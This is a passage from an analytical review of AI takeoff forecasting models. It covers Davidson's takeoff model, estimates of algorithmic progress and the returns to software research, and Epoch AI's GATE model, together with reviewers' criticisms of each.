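| Image recognition, computation needed to run a model | 2.9 | 1.1 |
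| Image recognition, increase in computing power that better algorithms are worth | 4 | 1.5 |
| General algorithms, on problems with a billion data points | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Grace's survey of six areas of computing | 7 | 2 |

The estimate in the first row depends heavily on judgement. Davidson lowers it from 2.9 to 2.2 because work on this particular benchmark may have grown faster than computer vision as a whole, then to 1.7 because researchers had paid little attention to efficiency before 2012, so some of the gains may have been a one-off. The last reduction, to 1.1, assumes that r will have fallen a third of the way to zero by the time of AGI. The estimate for general algorithms is just as sensitive to the choice of problem size. For problems with a million data points instead of a billion, it falls below 1 even before its last reduction, which accounts for the growing scale of hardware.

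Davidson puts the chance of acceleration at about 50% if AI researchers only reduce the computation needed to run existing abilities. He raises it to 85% because AI researchers could also train more capable systems. An experiment with the game-playing program AlphaZero on the board game Hex supports this. Ten times more training computation reduced the computation needed to play at a given level by a factor of 15. Better training methods could therefore indirectly reduce the computation needed to run AI researchers, by producing more capable ones. In a simple model based on this result, Davidson adds the returns to training efficiency and running efficiency, and only their sum has to exceed 1 for acceleration.

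Davidson then lowers his estimates because the stock of chips is fixed. Each doubling of efficiency halves the computation that an experiment needs, so the same chips can run twice as many experiments. Experiments would therefore block efficiency gains only if each doubling needed more than twice as many of them as the last, which he considers unlikely. The argument is weaker for more capable models, whose experiments may not come to need less computation, so he lowers r from 3 to 2 and the probability of acceleration from 85% to 70%. He lowers the probability further, to 65%, because software progress may depend on ever larger hardware. If acceleration happens, he expects it to last for two to three orders of magnitude of software progress.

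The appendix's r of 2 is well above the main model's 1.25. The two are not directly comparable, because the appendix counts all gains in useful cognitive work per FLOP, while the main model starts from the computation needed to train a system to a fixed level. But the feedback after full automation depends on useful work, so the main model's default may understate that feedback.

### Which inputs matter most

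Davidson ranks the training requirement for AGI first and the effective FLOP gap second among the inputs that are both important and uncertain. The returns to software research (r) matter less. Raising r from 1.25 to 2.5 brings AGI about three years closer and shortens takeoff.

For comparison, effective compute in Cotra's model initially grows by 0.36 OOMs a year. At that pace, each additional OOM in the training requirement delays AGI by almost three years. Doubling r therefore shifts the AGI date by roughly as much as changing the training requirement by one OOM. Davidson considers requirements from 10^30 to above 10^38.

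A similar calculation gives the length of takeoff, leaving out AI's own contribution. After an initial rush to build larger training runs, Davidson expects spending on them to grow by 22% a year. If FLOP per dollar keeps growing at its recent 25% and software grows at 31%, effective compute grows at 78%. Crossing a gap of four OOMs then takes almost 12 years. Halving the gap halves the time, while doubling r with the four-OOM gap reduces it to about eight and a half years.

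In Davidson's medium scenario, takeoff lasts 5 years if AI helps with research and production, and 14 years if it doesn't. Across all his scenarios, AI's help makes effective compute cross the gap about two and a half times as fast. These figures include AI's help with hardware research and the wider economy as well as with software.

If the AGI requirement stays the same, a larger gap makes takeoff slower but AGI earlier, because weaker AI systems arrive sooner and have longer to help with research.

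Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn from Davidson's ranges. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports medians of 2045 for AGI and 3.6 years for takeoff, counting only the runs that reach AGI before 2100. Economic change in the model is more likely to be gradual when the training requirement is higher. The world economy has a 74% chance of completing a four-year doubling before it starts a one-year doubling if the median requirement is 10^36 FLOP, and a 49% chance if the median is 10^31.

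### Kokotajlo's case for a higher r

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecasts, thought r should be 2.5. He argued that the data give this value and that the halving comes from judgement.

Much of the case for halving weakens over time. Cotra thought researchers could not yet work directly on the system in question, but by the time AI does all the research, that system exists and researchers can measure its efficiency. The argument may justify assuming slower progress before AGI, but it gives little reason to use a low r afterwards. Davidson's expectation that r will fall as software nears its ceiling is a better reason for caution, but the model already includes that fall separately.

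Kokotajlo also lowered the training requirement by six and a half OOMs, from 10^36 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP, and the gap from four OOMs to two, since a lower requirement leaves less room for a large gap. With these settings, AI does 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and runaway growth begins in mid-2028. That date comes mostly from the lower training requirement. He described the changes to r and the gap as optional.

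Estimating r from later measurements of software progress also requires a growth rate for research effort. Ho and colleagues' halving time of about eight months for language models corresponds to growth of 104% a year, twice the AlexNet rate. Besiroglu's figures show research on language processing growing 36% a year, much faster than research on computer vision. Dividing 104% by 36% gives an r of 2.9, or about 1.4 after halving it as Davidson did. On these numbers, his forecast of software growth was far too low, but his estimate of r was close because software and research effort both grew faster than he assumed. Like the original calculation, this one is weakened by its reliance on counts of authors.

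### Criticisms and Davidson's answers

The most detailed criticism is in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an unsigned review by someone who studied the model closely. The reviewer thought the report was close to the best this kind of analysis can achieve, but expected reality to differ from it substantially.

One reviewer argued that the effective FLOP gap should measure the distance between the easiest and the hardest valuable tasks for AI. The extra computation a program needs to go from amateur to champion at Go would therefore be nearly irrelevant as evidence, because AI passed the whole human range at Go while it was still far below human level in other fields. The reviewer also objected to averaging estimates that are lower bounds, since the gap must be at least as large as the largest of them. Both points imply a larger gap and a slower takeoff. Davidson agrees that comparisons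 within one field underestimate the gap, and gives more weight to differences between fields. But he still includes the narrower comparisons in a weighted average that informs his estimate of four orders of magnitude.

The reviewer's more fundamental objection is to the software equation, which assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computation at every scale. The reviewer compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the older LSTM design. In the scaling study the reviewer used, prediction error falls faster with computation for transformers, so their advantage grows with the size of the training run, by a factor of about 150 between 10^24 and 10^36 FLOP. Three advances of this kind before AGI would add a factor of several million that a measurement at today's scale misses.

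Davidson has a different concern about scale. If algorithms improve mainly because researchers adapt them to larger hardware, progress would slow when the hardware stopped growing. He cites a test comparing a 1998 chess program with one from 2021. When searching few positions, as on old hardware, the newer program needed 100 times less computation to match the older one. With 100 times more search, it needed about 500 times less. But the difference in playing strength was slightly larger on the old hardware, so the result depends on the measure. Davidson concludes that software progress probably depends on scale to some extent. This is compatible with the reviewer's conclusion that growing training runs would bring AGI sooner than the model predicts, and that software progress would then be less able to accelerate on a fixed stock of chips.

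The reviewer also wanted the takeoff model to let more computation for running an AI system make up for less computation in training it. A system that is not quite good enough at a task may succeed if it can think for longer or make many attempts. The default version omits this tradeoff, although the reviewer found the outputs very sensitive to it. Davidson includes it in a separate version, in which AI automates software research much earlier because so much computation is available to run it.

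The simulation also has no separate delay for putting AI to use, though Davidson allows for a year of adaptation in his definition of what AI can readily do. Growth can approach infinity only if the time between an improvement and its use in further research shrinks towards zero, so any fixed minimum delay rules it out. Davidson does not expect long delays inside AI research, where firms have strong reasons to adopt new systems quickly.

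Under the formula for the task thresholds, a higher AGI requirement can also make the wake-up come earlier. Suppose a forecaster raises their estimate of the AGI requirement from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP, but still expects AI to do 20% of tasks at 10^32. The gap widens from four OOMs to seven, and the formula spreads out the lower thresholds as well, so the requirement for 5% of tasks falls by a factor of about 12. Since the wake-up happens when AI can do 6% of tasks, it comes about two and a half years earlier, even though the forecaster has learned nothing about easy tasks. Davidson acknowledges that a differently shaped distribution of thresholds would change the results somewhat, but he suspects that the size of the gap matters more.

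The reviewer's doubts about validation are harder to answer. The reviewer suggests starting the model in 2012 and checking whether it reproduces the following ten years, or finding predictions that could fail by about 2027. Crox's later comparison tests only the part of the model in which people do the research, and the model did badly on software growth. Davidson could not have tested the rest because there had been no period of largely automated research.

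A new technique could produce a jump that no smooth law captures. A reviewer gave the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before answering. This gives a model abilities that don't show up in measures of training efficiency on a fixed task. Davidson gives a probability of about 6% to a jump around the human level worth more than ten years of earlier progress. He starts from a survey of 38 technological trends, about half of which contained large jumps, and lowers that share because the survey had looked for jumps and recent AI progress had been continuous.

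Davidson concedes a related problem with the concept of software efficiency. The first algorithm to achieve a new ability often does so with orders of magnitude less computation than any earlier algorithm would have needed. But in the model, the computation required for every ability, including those nobody has yet achieved, falls gradually from its 2020 value. He suggests that a better account of new abilities might imply that no training run of about 10^36 FLOP could have produced AGI with 2020 algorithms.

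## Estimates of the rate and the returns in 2024

Davidson took his rate of software progress from image recognition and estimated the returns to research by dividing one growth rate by another. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI improved on both estimates in two studies that later models, including GATE, borrow from. One measures how fast language models became more efficient, and the other estimates how much software progress a given amount of research produces.

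### The halving time for language models

Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and 25 evaluations of their own. About 231 of the models, dating from 2012 to 2023, had enough information to use. The benchmarks are two collections of Wikipedia articles and an older set of texts called the Penn Treebank. A model predicts these texts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its loss measures how badly it predicts.

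The models differ in size, training data and loss all at once, so a direct comparison says little about software. Ho and colleagues therefore started from a scaling law for loss and let model size and training data become more productive each year:

loss = E + A / (N × e^(n × t))^a + B / (D × e^(d × t))^b

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and t is the time in years since a reference date. E is the loss that no model can avoid, though most versions leave it out because the data barely constrain it. A, B, a and b are constants. The rates n and d measure software progress. If d is 0.69, for example, a lab needs half as much data each year for the same effect. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so savings on parameters and data multiply, and their growth rates add up:

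halving time = ln 2 / (n + d)

The researchers tried about 90 versions of this equation and judged each by how well it predicted models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gives a halving time of 6.1 months, and pooling the estimates from different versions gives 7.5 months. The headline figure is about 8 months, with a 90% interval from roughly 2 to 22 months. Ho and colleagues' first draft, released in March 2024, had a narrower interval of 5 to 14 months.

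Modellers usually quote this result as a threefold gain each year, but the final interval runs from about 1.5-fold to 64-fold, which includes rates slower than the AlexNet trend.

The central rate implies a software gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, while the computation used in training grew about a millionfold. That is 4.3 OOMs from software and 6 from computation, so computation contributed a little under 60% of the growth in effective compute.

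Ho and colleagues also estimated how much of the fall in loss came from computation and how much from algorithms. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages what each factor adds across all the orders in which the factors could be added. They attributed 60–95% of the fall to computation and 5–40% to algorithms. The share from algorithms is smaller in later comparisons, falling from about 24% of the improvement between a 2012 network and GPT-3 to 7% between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3. The most likely reason is that computation grew faster, since the rate of algorithmic progress did not clearly fall.

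Nobody has observed a 22,000-fold saving directly, and the largest gains in the dataset are below 10,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain in small training runs, which suggests that much of the rest depends on scale.

### What the estimate leaves out

The largest omission is post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text. Examples include fine-tuning, prompting the model to reason step by step, and combining it with search. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists estimates that a single post-training technique usually improves a model as much as using 5 to 30 times more training computation would, and that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks. These figures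 are hard to convert into a yearly rate because developers publish little about how much computation post-training uses. But they suggest that 8 months is too long a halving time for software progress as a whole.

The method also cannot separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data. In the preferred fit, almost all the software gains come from using data more efficiently, which could mean that the data improved. This is weak evidence, though, since small changes to the fitting procedure can attribute the gains to more efficient use of parameters instead.

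Whitfill (2025) raises a more serious objection in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The equation assumes that all labs have equally good software in a given year. Suppose instead that labs with better methods train on less data, because they can release a leading model without more. Models trained on large datasets will then perform worse than they would have with those better methods, so the fit underestimates the value of data and attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time. If the labs with the best methods also have the largest datasets, the bias is in the opposite direction.

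The error could be large. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year appears as 93% when the correlation between data and unmeasured software quality is −0.5, and as 16.5% when it is +0.5. Controlled experiments put the exponent on data at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. Because the estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to this exponent, Whitfill calculates as a first pass that Ho and colleagues overstate progress about ninefold, which would lengthen an 8-month halving time to six years.

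That correction looks too large. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, with its gpt-oss-20b, from 2025. The newer model used about the same training computation but does much better on a broad multiple-choice exam, which implies that software efficiency grew two- to fivefold a year. If the halving time were six years, efficiency would not have doubled between the two. Whitfill also warns that the exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset.

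### Returns in chess and other fields

Davidson's division gives the right r only under fairly special conditions, such as when research input and software efficiency have both grown steadily for a long time. Erdil and colleagues instead add random noise to the growth law, so the same research effort can produce more progress in one month than in another. They then estimate the values of lambda and beta that make the observed history most likely.

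Estimating the returns to research requires a detailed record of both research input and results, which is rare. The best record the researchers found was for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers regularly measure how much stronger new versions have become, and the researchers converted these gains into software efficiency using a known relation between playing strength and computing time. A public platform also records how many tests of proposed changes it completes each day. This gave them 255 measurements of efficiency over about a decade and daily data on research input. For most other kinds of software, they had only an average rate of improvement over many years.

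The Stockfish data give a lambda of 0.39, a beta of 0.48 and an r of 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. The central estimate of r is below 1, the threshold for acceleration on a fixed stock of chips, but the data do not rule out a value above 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes this as weak evidence against runaway progress.

Dividing the 55% annual growth in Stockfish's efficiency by the 23% annual growth in its testing gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. Under the fitted law, testing that grows by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year in the long run. Stockfish improved much faster than that, partly because of a sudden jump in 2020, when developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions, so simple division overstates the returns.

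Erdil and colleagues had only a single average rate of progress for each of four other fields, and they measured research input by the number of people who had written relevant papers. For each field, they began with a broad prior for r, with 90% of the probability between 0.03 and 37, and updated it on that one observation.

| Field | Halving time | Median r | 90% interval | r by simple division |
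|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers (logic problems) | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes 1, and that field has perhaps the weakest data. The two-year halving time comes from a paper's general statement that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware, combined with the usual two-year doubling for hardware. The medians for vision and reinforcement learning closely match the last column, but this offers little reassurance because the researchers used simple division to set part of their prior.

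The computer vision figure measures training computation, and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much experience a system needs. The threshold of 1 applies to the computation needed to run a system, which neither figure measures.

### Why the data rarely separate lambda from beta

Suppose research input grows by 20% a year and software efficiency by 25%. Then r is 1.25, but a lambda of 1 with a beta of 0.8 fits as well as a lambda of 0.4 with a beta of 0.32. Researchers can tell the two apart only if research input rises or falls sharply while software efficiency stays near its previous trend, which would show how strongly progress responds. Another decade of the same growth would not help, because each year repeats the same ratio.

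Erdil and colleagues calculate the effective sample size for estimating lambda and beta separately by multiplying the number of observations by 1 − rho², where rho is the correlation between the logarithms of input and output. For American productivity and research from 1948 to 2014, rho is 0.974, so the 67 yearly observations give an effective sample size of about three.

This problem is less severe for Stockfish because the amount of testing rose and fell. But people may run more tests when development looks promising, which would distort the estimate of lambda, and the researchers found no way to correct for this. For computer vision, the 90% interval for lambda is 0.29 to 6.

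### How leaving out experiments biases r

Computation for experiments has grown quickly. An estimate of r that counts only people will be too high, because it attributes to them progress that partly came from more experiments.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, illustrate this with growth rates based on an AI lab. In continuous terms, software efficiency grows by 110% a year, research labour by 85% and research computation by 130%. With labour as the only input, r is 110 / 85, or about 1.3. Suppose instead that research input combines the two as follows, where K is computation and L is labour:

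I = K^(2/3) × L^(1/3)

Research input then grows by about 115% a year, and r falls to just under 1.

The effect is larger once AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software increases L but not K, so research input grows only a third as fast as software efficiency, and progress accelerates only if r exceeds 3 instead of 1. This result depends on the two-thirds weight for computation and on how far extra thinking can replace experiments, and past data do not establish either.

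This also complicates the use of the Stockfish estimate, which measures research input by the number of tests, and those tests are experiments run on computers. The r of 0.825 is therefore better evidence about the returns to extra testing than about what a large number of AI researchers could achieve with a fixed testing budget.

### Measured rates in 2025 and 2026

Most newer estimates for language models are higher than threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of ability, which allows comparisons between models that were never run on the same benchmark. Its main method gives a sixfold gain a year, with results ranging from twofold to fiftyfold across model families. Two alternative methods give tenfold and twentyfold.

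*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, gives an estimate at the high end. It fits a line through the models that reached a given level of ability with less training computation than any earlier model. For 2023 to 2025, with post-training included, it finds an efficiency gain of 16- to 60-fold a year. Catching up is probably easier than extending the frontier, because followers can copy methods and train on the outputs of stronger models.

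Fitting a trend to only a few models can also give absurd results. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the training computation. Extended over a year, that difference would imply an efficiency gain of more than 200 million-fold.

At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed. This does not necessarily contradict the higher figures, since it excludes gains from better data and from scale.

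Some of the apparent agreement on a threefold or fourfold gain may be a coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources with halving times between 6 and 8 months: Ho and colleagues' study of text prediction, a guess by Anthropic head Dario Amodei, and an estimate based on the prices of open models.

Anson Ho's best guess for Epoch AI is that algorithmic progress is tenfold a year, including post-training as far as possible. This seems a reasonable summary, mainly because several methods indicate rapid progress, but the range of twofold to fiftyfold matters more than the central estimate. With the same figures for research inputs, replacing a threefold gain with a tenfold one roughly doubles any r calculated by division. In Ho and Whitfill's example, r would rise to about 2, still below 3.

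### A ten-year projection

The table shows how much software would improve over ten years if each rate stayed constant and there were no ceiling.

| Assumption | Yearly factor | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year halving time (Cotra's main anchors) | 1.4 | 1.5 OOMs |
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6 | 2 OOMs |
| Eight-month halving time (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 2.8 | 4.5 OOMs |
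| Epoch AI, best guess in 2026 | 10 | 10 OOMs |
| MIRI, catch-up progress | 16–60 | 12–18 OOMs |

Moving from a two-year to an eight-month halving time raises the ten-year gain from 32-fold to about 33,000-fold, a difference of three orders of magnitude (OOMs). Gaining three OOMs from physical computation would take about 11 years at the pace Cotra first assumed for chips and spending, 0.27 OOMs a year.

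The faster rates also make the ceiling much more important. Cotra's medium-horizon anchor allows three OOMs of software progress. Software would reach that limit in less than seven years with an eight-month halving time, and in three years with tenfold gains each year.

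## Epoch's GATE model in March 2025, where investment buys software progress

In Epoch AI's GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) model, software progress depends on the money spent on research, whereas in Davidson's model it depends on the research tasks that people and AI systems do. An imaginary planner runs GATE's world economy and divides each year's output among new chips, hardware research, software research, ordinary investment and consumption. The planner also divides the available computation between training AI systems and running them. It aims to maximise the lifetime wellbeing of an average household, and by default it knows in advance how much computation every step of automation will take.

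In GATE, spending on AI increases effective compute, which lets AI do more of the economy's tasks. This automation raises output, which funds more spending on AI. GATE also uses Davidson's effective FLOP gap, but sets it at about six orders of magnitude (OOMs) instead of four.

### Software reaches every chip at once

Hardware research and software research both make effective compute cheaper, but they work at different speeds. If C is the world's stock of effective compute, then:

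change in C per year = (growth rate of S) × C − 0.3 × C + (new chips, in FLOP per year) × S

The first term applies the growth in software efficiency to the entire stock. The second is the 30% of chips that wear out each year. Better hardware appears only in the third term, because it makes new chips more powerful but not old ones.

Suppose the world spends just enough each year to replace worn-out chips. If software efficiency doubles, effective compute doubles immediately. If chips become twice as powerful for the same price, effective compute is only 26% higher after a year and takes 2.3 years to rise by 50%. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch, considers this distinction critical for modelling investment and had not seen it in an earlier model.

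### The software law and its default values

GATE combines the growth law with a gradual ceiling:

growth rate of S = theta × S^(−beta) × I^lambda × (log S_max − log S) / (log S_max − log S_0)

I is yearly spending on software research in dollars, and S_0 is the software level at the start of 2025, set to 1. With a ceiling of 10^4, the last factor halves growth once software has improved a hundredfold.

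| Quantity | Default | Range | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial growth of S | 70% a year | doubling in 8 months to 2 years | AlexNet trend |
| Lambda | 0.14 | 0.0625 to 1 | 0.4 × 0.35 |
| Beta (GATE's phi) | 0.32 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.4 / 1.25 |
| Initial spending | $5 billion a year | $1 billion to $25 billion | 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each |
| Ceiling | 10^4 | 50 to 10^8 | three rough arguments |

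Epoch AI based the initial growth rate on the 16-month halving time rather than the faster ones from later studies. Its reason was the same argument about narrow benchmarks that Cotra made, although her adjustment was larger.

A doubling every 16 months is an increase of 68% a year, but the law uses continuous growth, where 70% means a doubling every 12 months. Since the simulation runs in yearly steps, it may treat 70% as a yearly increase instead. If growth stays constant, the two readings of 70% differ by a factor of more than five after ten years.

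The 0.4 in lambda is the Stockfish estimate, which GATE applies to human labour instead of tests. GATE multiplies it by 0.35 to convert labour into dollars, assuming that 1% more spending brings only 0.35% more research labour, presumably because much of the extra money goes into higher pay for scarce researchers. The resulting lambda of 0.14 is so low that the planner has to multiply spending by about 140 to double the pace of software progress.

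Beta is 0.4 divided by returns of 1.25. The 1.25 is a rounded judgement based on Erdil and colleagues' estimates for several fields, and it happens to match Davidson's default. Given beta, theta is the constant that makes the law produce 70% growth at the start.

The model's technical appendix contradicts itself on three of these values:

- **Lambda** is 0.0625 in the table of defaults and 0.14 in the text. Since 0.0625 is the product of the low estimates for its two factors (0.25 × 0.25), the table probably has the default and the lower bound the wrong way round.
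- **Initial spending** is $5 billion in the table and $10 billion in the text, although the calculation in the text comes to $5 billion.
- **The ceiling** is 10^4 in the table and 10^5 in the text.

The stated theta of 0.0307 resolves the first two, because it gives 70% growth only with a lambda of 0.14 and spending of $5 billion. With the same theta and a lambda of 0.0625, software would initially grow 12% a year. Epoch's online documentation sets the ceiling at 10^4, with a range of 100 to 10^12.

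### Three arguments for the ceiling

Epoch calls the ceiling "highly speculative" and supports it with three rough arguments.

In one calculation, Epoch estimates the least computation that could train an image classifier. A theoretical result by Bubeck and Sellke implies that a network needs at least n × d parameters to fit its data smoothly. Epoch takes n as the 1,000 classes in a standard image collection and d as the roughly 40 dimensions along which the images vary, which gives 40,000 parameters. An image divides into about 4,000 patches, and Epoch assumes that better algorithms could reduce that number to 400. With 1,000 images, training would take 6 × 40,000 × 400,000, or about 10^11 FLOP. One of the best existing classifiers took 4 × 10^21 FLOP, so there would be room for about ten orders of magnitude of improvement. The calculation in effect allows only one image per class, so its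 result is closer to a theoretical minimum than to what researchers should expect to reach.

A comparison with the brain gives a ceiling of about 12 OOMs. Davidson's central estimate for training AGI is 10^36 FLOP, while a human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first 30 years. The ceiling depends on the training estimate, so a forecaster who thinks AGI needs only 10^30 FLOP would get six OOMs.

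The last argument extrapolates from past progress. Software for vision and language has improved by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or roughly four orders of magnitude since 2014, and Epoch thinks another four are more likely than not.

The default of four OOMs is low given these arguments. Two of them suggest ten OOMs or more, and the third gives better than even odds of reaching four, so Epoch's median should be somewhat higher than that. The choice seems to reflect caution about how much of the theoretically possible progress researchers can achieve. The default is also restrictive by recent measurements. At Anson Ho's best guess of a tenfold gain each year, software progress would reach the four-OOM limit by the end of 2028.

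### Ten years of constant spending

Suppose spending on software research stays at $5 billion a year and there is no ceiling. The law then becomes:

dS/dt = 0.7 × S^(1 − 0.32)

Starting from S = 1, the solution is:

S = (1 + 0.32 × 0.7 × t)^(1 / 0.32)

After ten years, software efficiency has risen by a factor of 3.24^3.125, or about 39. If growth had continued at 70%, the gain would have been e^7, or about 1,100-fold. If the 70% is a yearly increase instead of a continuous rate, the two gains are about 31-fold and 200-fold.

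Epoch's documentation gives a different difficulty exponent. It lists lambda as 0.14 but the ratio of lambda to beta as 1.25, which implies a beta of 0.11. This one discrepancy matters more than the three in the appendix:

| Difficulty exponent (beta) | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10^5 | Ceiling of 10^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 (technical appendix) | 39 | 26 | 24 |
| 0.11 (documentation) | 176 | 72 | 59 |
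| 0 (research never gets harder) | 1,100 | 190 | 135 |

*Gain in software efficiency after ten years of constant spending, calculated from GATE's law.*

In the first row, the ceiling makes little difference over ten years because rising difficulty has already slowed progress. The ceiling matters much more if research stays easy. With a beta of 0, a ceiling of 10^4 reduces the gain by a factor of eight, even though software has covered only about half the distance to it.

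If the planner spends a hundred times as much from the first day, the ten-year software gain rises only from 24-fold to about 74-fold, assuming a beta of 0.32 and a ceiling of 10^4. Software progress in GATE therefore depends more on how hard research becomes than on spending.

### Why software does not speed itself up

The technical appendix's values for lambda (0.14) and beta (0.32) give a ratio of about 0.44. This ratio is not comparable with a labour-based r of 1.25, though it looks like an r far below 1, the threshold for acceleration on a fixed stock of chips.

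The threshold of 1 applies if research input rises in step with software efficiency. GATE measures research input in dollars, so that input stays the same even if a better algorithm doubles the amount of AI labour each dollar buys.

The conversion factor of 0.35 also describes a market for scarce human researchers. It should be higher for AI researchers, because a lab can copy them. Users can raise lambda to allow for this, but the higher value then applies to the whole simulation, including the years when people still do the research.

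Better software can therefore speed up software research only by making the economy richer. Suppose AI does all the work and the planner always spends the same share of output on software research. Doubling S doubles the number of AI workers, which at most doubles output, and therefore research spending, once factories and other capital have caught up. The extra spending multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.14, or 1.10, while greater difficulty multiplies it by 2^(−0.32), or 0.80. Software's growth rate therefore falls by 12% with each doubling of S, even before the ceiling is included. For software progress to accelerate, each doubling of S would have to increase research spending almost fivefold.

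With the documentation's ratio of 1.25, growth would rise by 2% per doubling without a ceiling. But the gradual ceiling outweighs this small gain unless software is more than 15 orders of magnitude below its maximum, which is outside the widest range Epoch gives. In either version, lasting acceleration has to come from building more chips.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, accept that GATE has no software intelligence explosion in the usual sense, where AI systems improve themselves very quickly without much economic growth. They note that software could gain several OOMs in a year only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, such as 1,000% a year. This is because lambda is low. A gain of two OOMs in a year requires growth 6.6 times the initial rate, and reaching that through spending alone would take about 700,000 times the initial budget, or $3.5 quadrillion,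 which is more than 30 times world output.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) groups GATE with Davidson's model as models in which automating research shortens timelines, though in GATE it does so only indirectly. GATE's feedback also needs very large sums of money. Ege Erdil, who started the project, said in an interview with the Future of Life Institute that the $100 billion a year OpenAI was forecasting for 2029 would be nowhere near enough to make the economic feedback intense.

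### When automation arrives

In GATE, automating every task takes 10^36.5 effective FLOP, a figure that Epoch attributes to Cotra's biological anchors. The largest training run at the start of 2025 is 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Letting models compute for longer when they are used can supply up to 2.5 OOMs of the difference, so effective training compute has to grow by about 8.3 OOMs. Software can supply at most four of these if its ceiling is 10^4, and fewer than two if its ceiling is 50. The rest has to come from chips, either newly produced or moved into training by the planner.

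Cotra's estimates assumed the algorithms of 2020, while GATE measures software efficiency from 2025, so GATE appears to leave out five years of software progress. That progress would amount to about one order of magnitude if compute requirements halved every 16 months, or more than two if they halved every 8 months.

According to Epoch's launch article for *GATE*, the world could gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, even with modest returns to hardware and software research. The default simulation is much faster, with world output growing by 23% in 2027. Growth above 20% goes with about 30% of tasks being automated, which suggests that AI reaches that level within about three years of the simulation's start.

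These dates come mostly from enormous spending on chips. The planner devotes about $25 trillion to AI in 2025, almost a quarter of world output. Workers worldwide earn roughly $50 trillion a year, so a planner who is certain that full automation will arrive can justify spending huge sums to bring it forward by even a few years.

Potlogea and Ho consider 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They also ran the model with three optional restraints, in which investors undervalue research, investors are unsure whether AI can automate more than 30% of tasks, and displaced workers cannot move into other jobs. Growth still reaches 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it exceeds 30% around full automation. The first two restraints reduce initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far more than anyone was spending. They conclude that confident predictions in either direction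 are hard to defend, and that explosive growth is plausible in more circumstances than they had expected.

GATE's outputs are not Epoch AI's forecasts. The model's documentation describes them as conditional on its assumptions and recommends using them for general patterns instead of precise numbers. The simulation can also fail to find the planner's best choices, so Epoch AI advises users who get a strange result to change the inputs slightly and see whether it persists. In Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil's own median for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years away.

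Epoch lists the returns to hardware and software research among the inputs that matter most, along with the training requirement and the effective FLOP gap. Its documentation describes a full sensitivity analysis as planned, so Epoch has not published an estimate of how many years a change in the software ceiling or exponent would move the date. The ten-year calculations suggest that the effect is modest over the first decade. Under the default ceiling, replacing a beta of 0.32 with 0.11 adds only about 0.4 of the 8.3 OOMs that training has to gain. The software inputs should matter more in slower scenarios, where chip production grows less and small differences have longer to accumulate.

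### Objections from both sides

Economists mostly thought the results were too extreme. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), a podcast episode about GATE, Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin both put the chance of 23% growth in 2027 at around one in a thousand. Epoch had never endorsed the 23% figure, so Benzell and Fradkin's criticism of the model's structure is more useful. Fradkin thought the equations for hardware and software research relied on too many assumptions. He thought it would be better to let the planner buy effective compute directly, with a single number for how much each dollar adds. Benzell wanted more justification for the curve that converts effective compute into automated tasks.

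Fradkin's simplification would remove the distinction between upgrading old chips and buying new ones, which Golub regards as one of the model's main strengths. But the conflicting values for lambda, beta and the ceiling support Fradkin's point, since the detailed equations look more precise than the data behind them allow.

Golub asked how the results would change if software progress that looks exponential were really the early part of an S-shaped curve. GATE's ceiling already has a similar effect, because it slows progress from the start. How much this matters depends on where the ceiling is, and the arguments for putting it at four OOMs are speculative.

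The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reviewed GATE and thought it was far too conservative about AI itself. The model's 95th-percentile scenario was less aggressive than Greenblatt's median, and changing the inputs did not seem to fix this. Greenblatt called some of the assumptions about takeoff "fatal" because they amount to ignoring AI that works faster or better than people. Another objection was that GATE sets aside no computation for research experiments, which Greenblatt believed used more computation than either training or useful inference.

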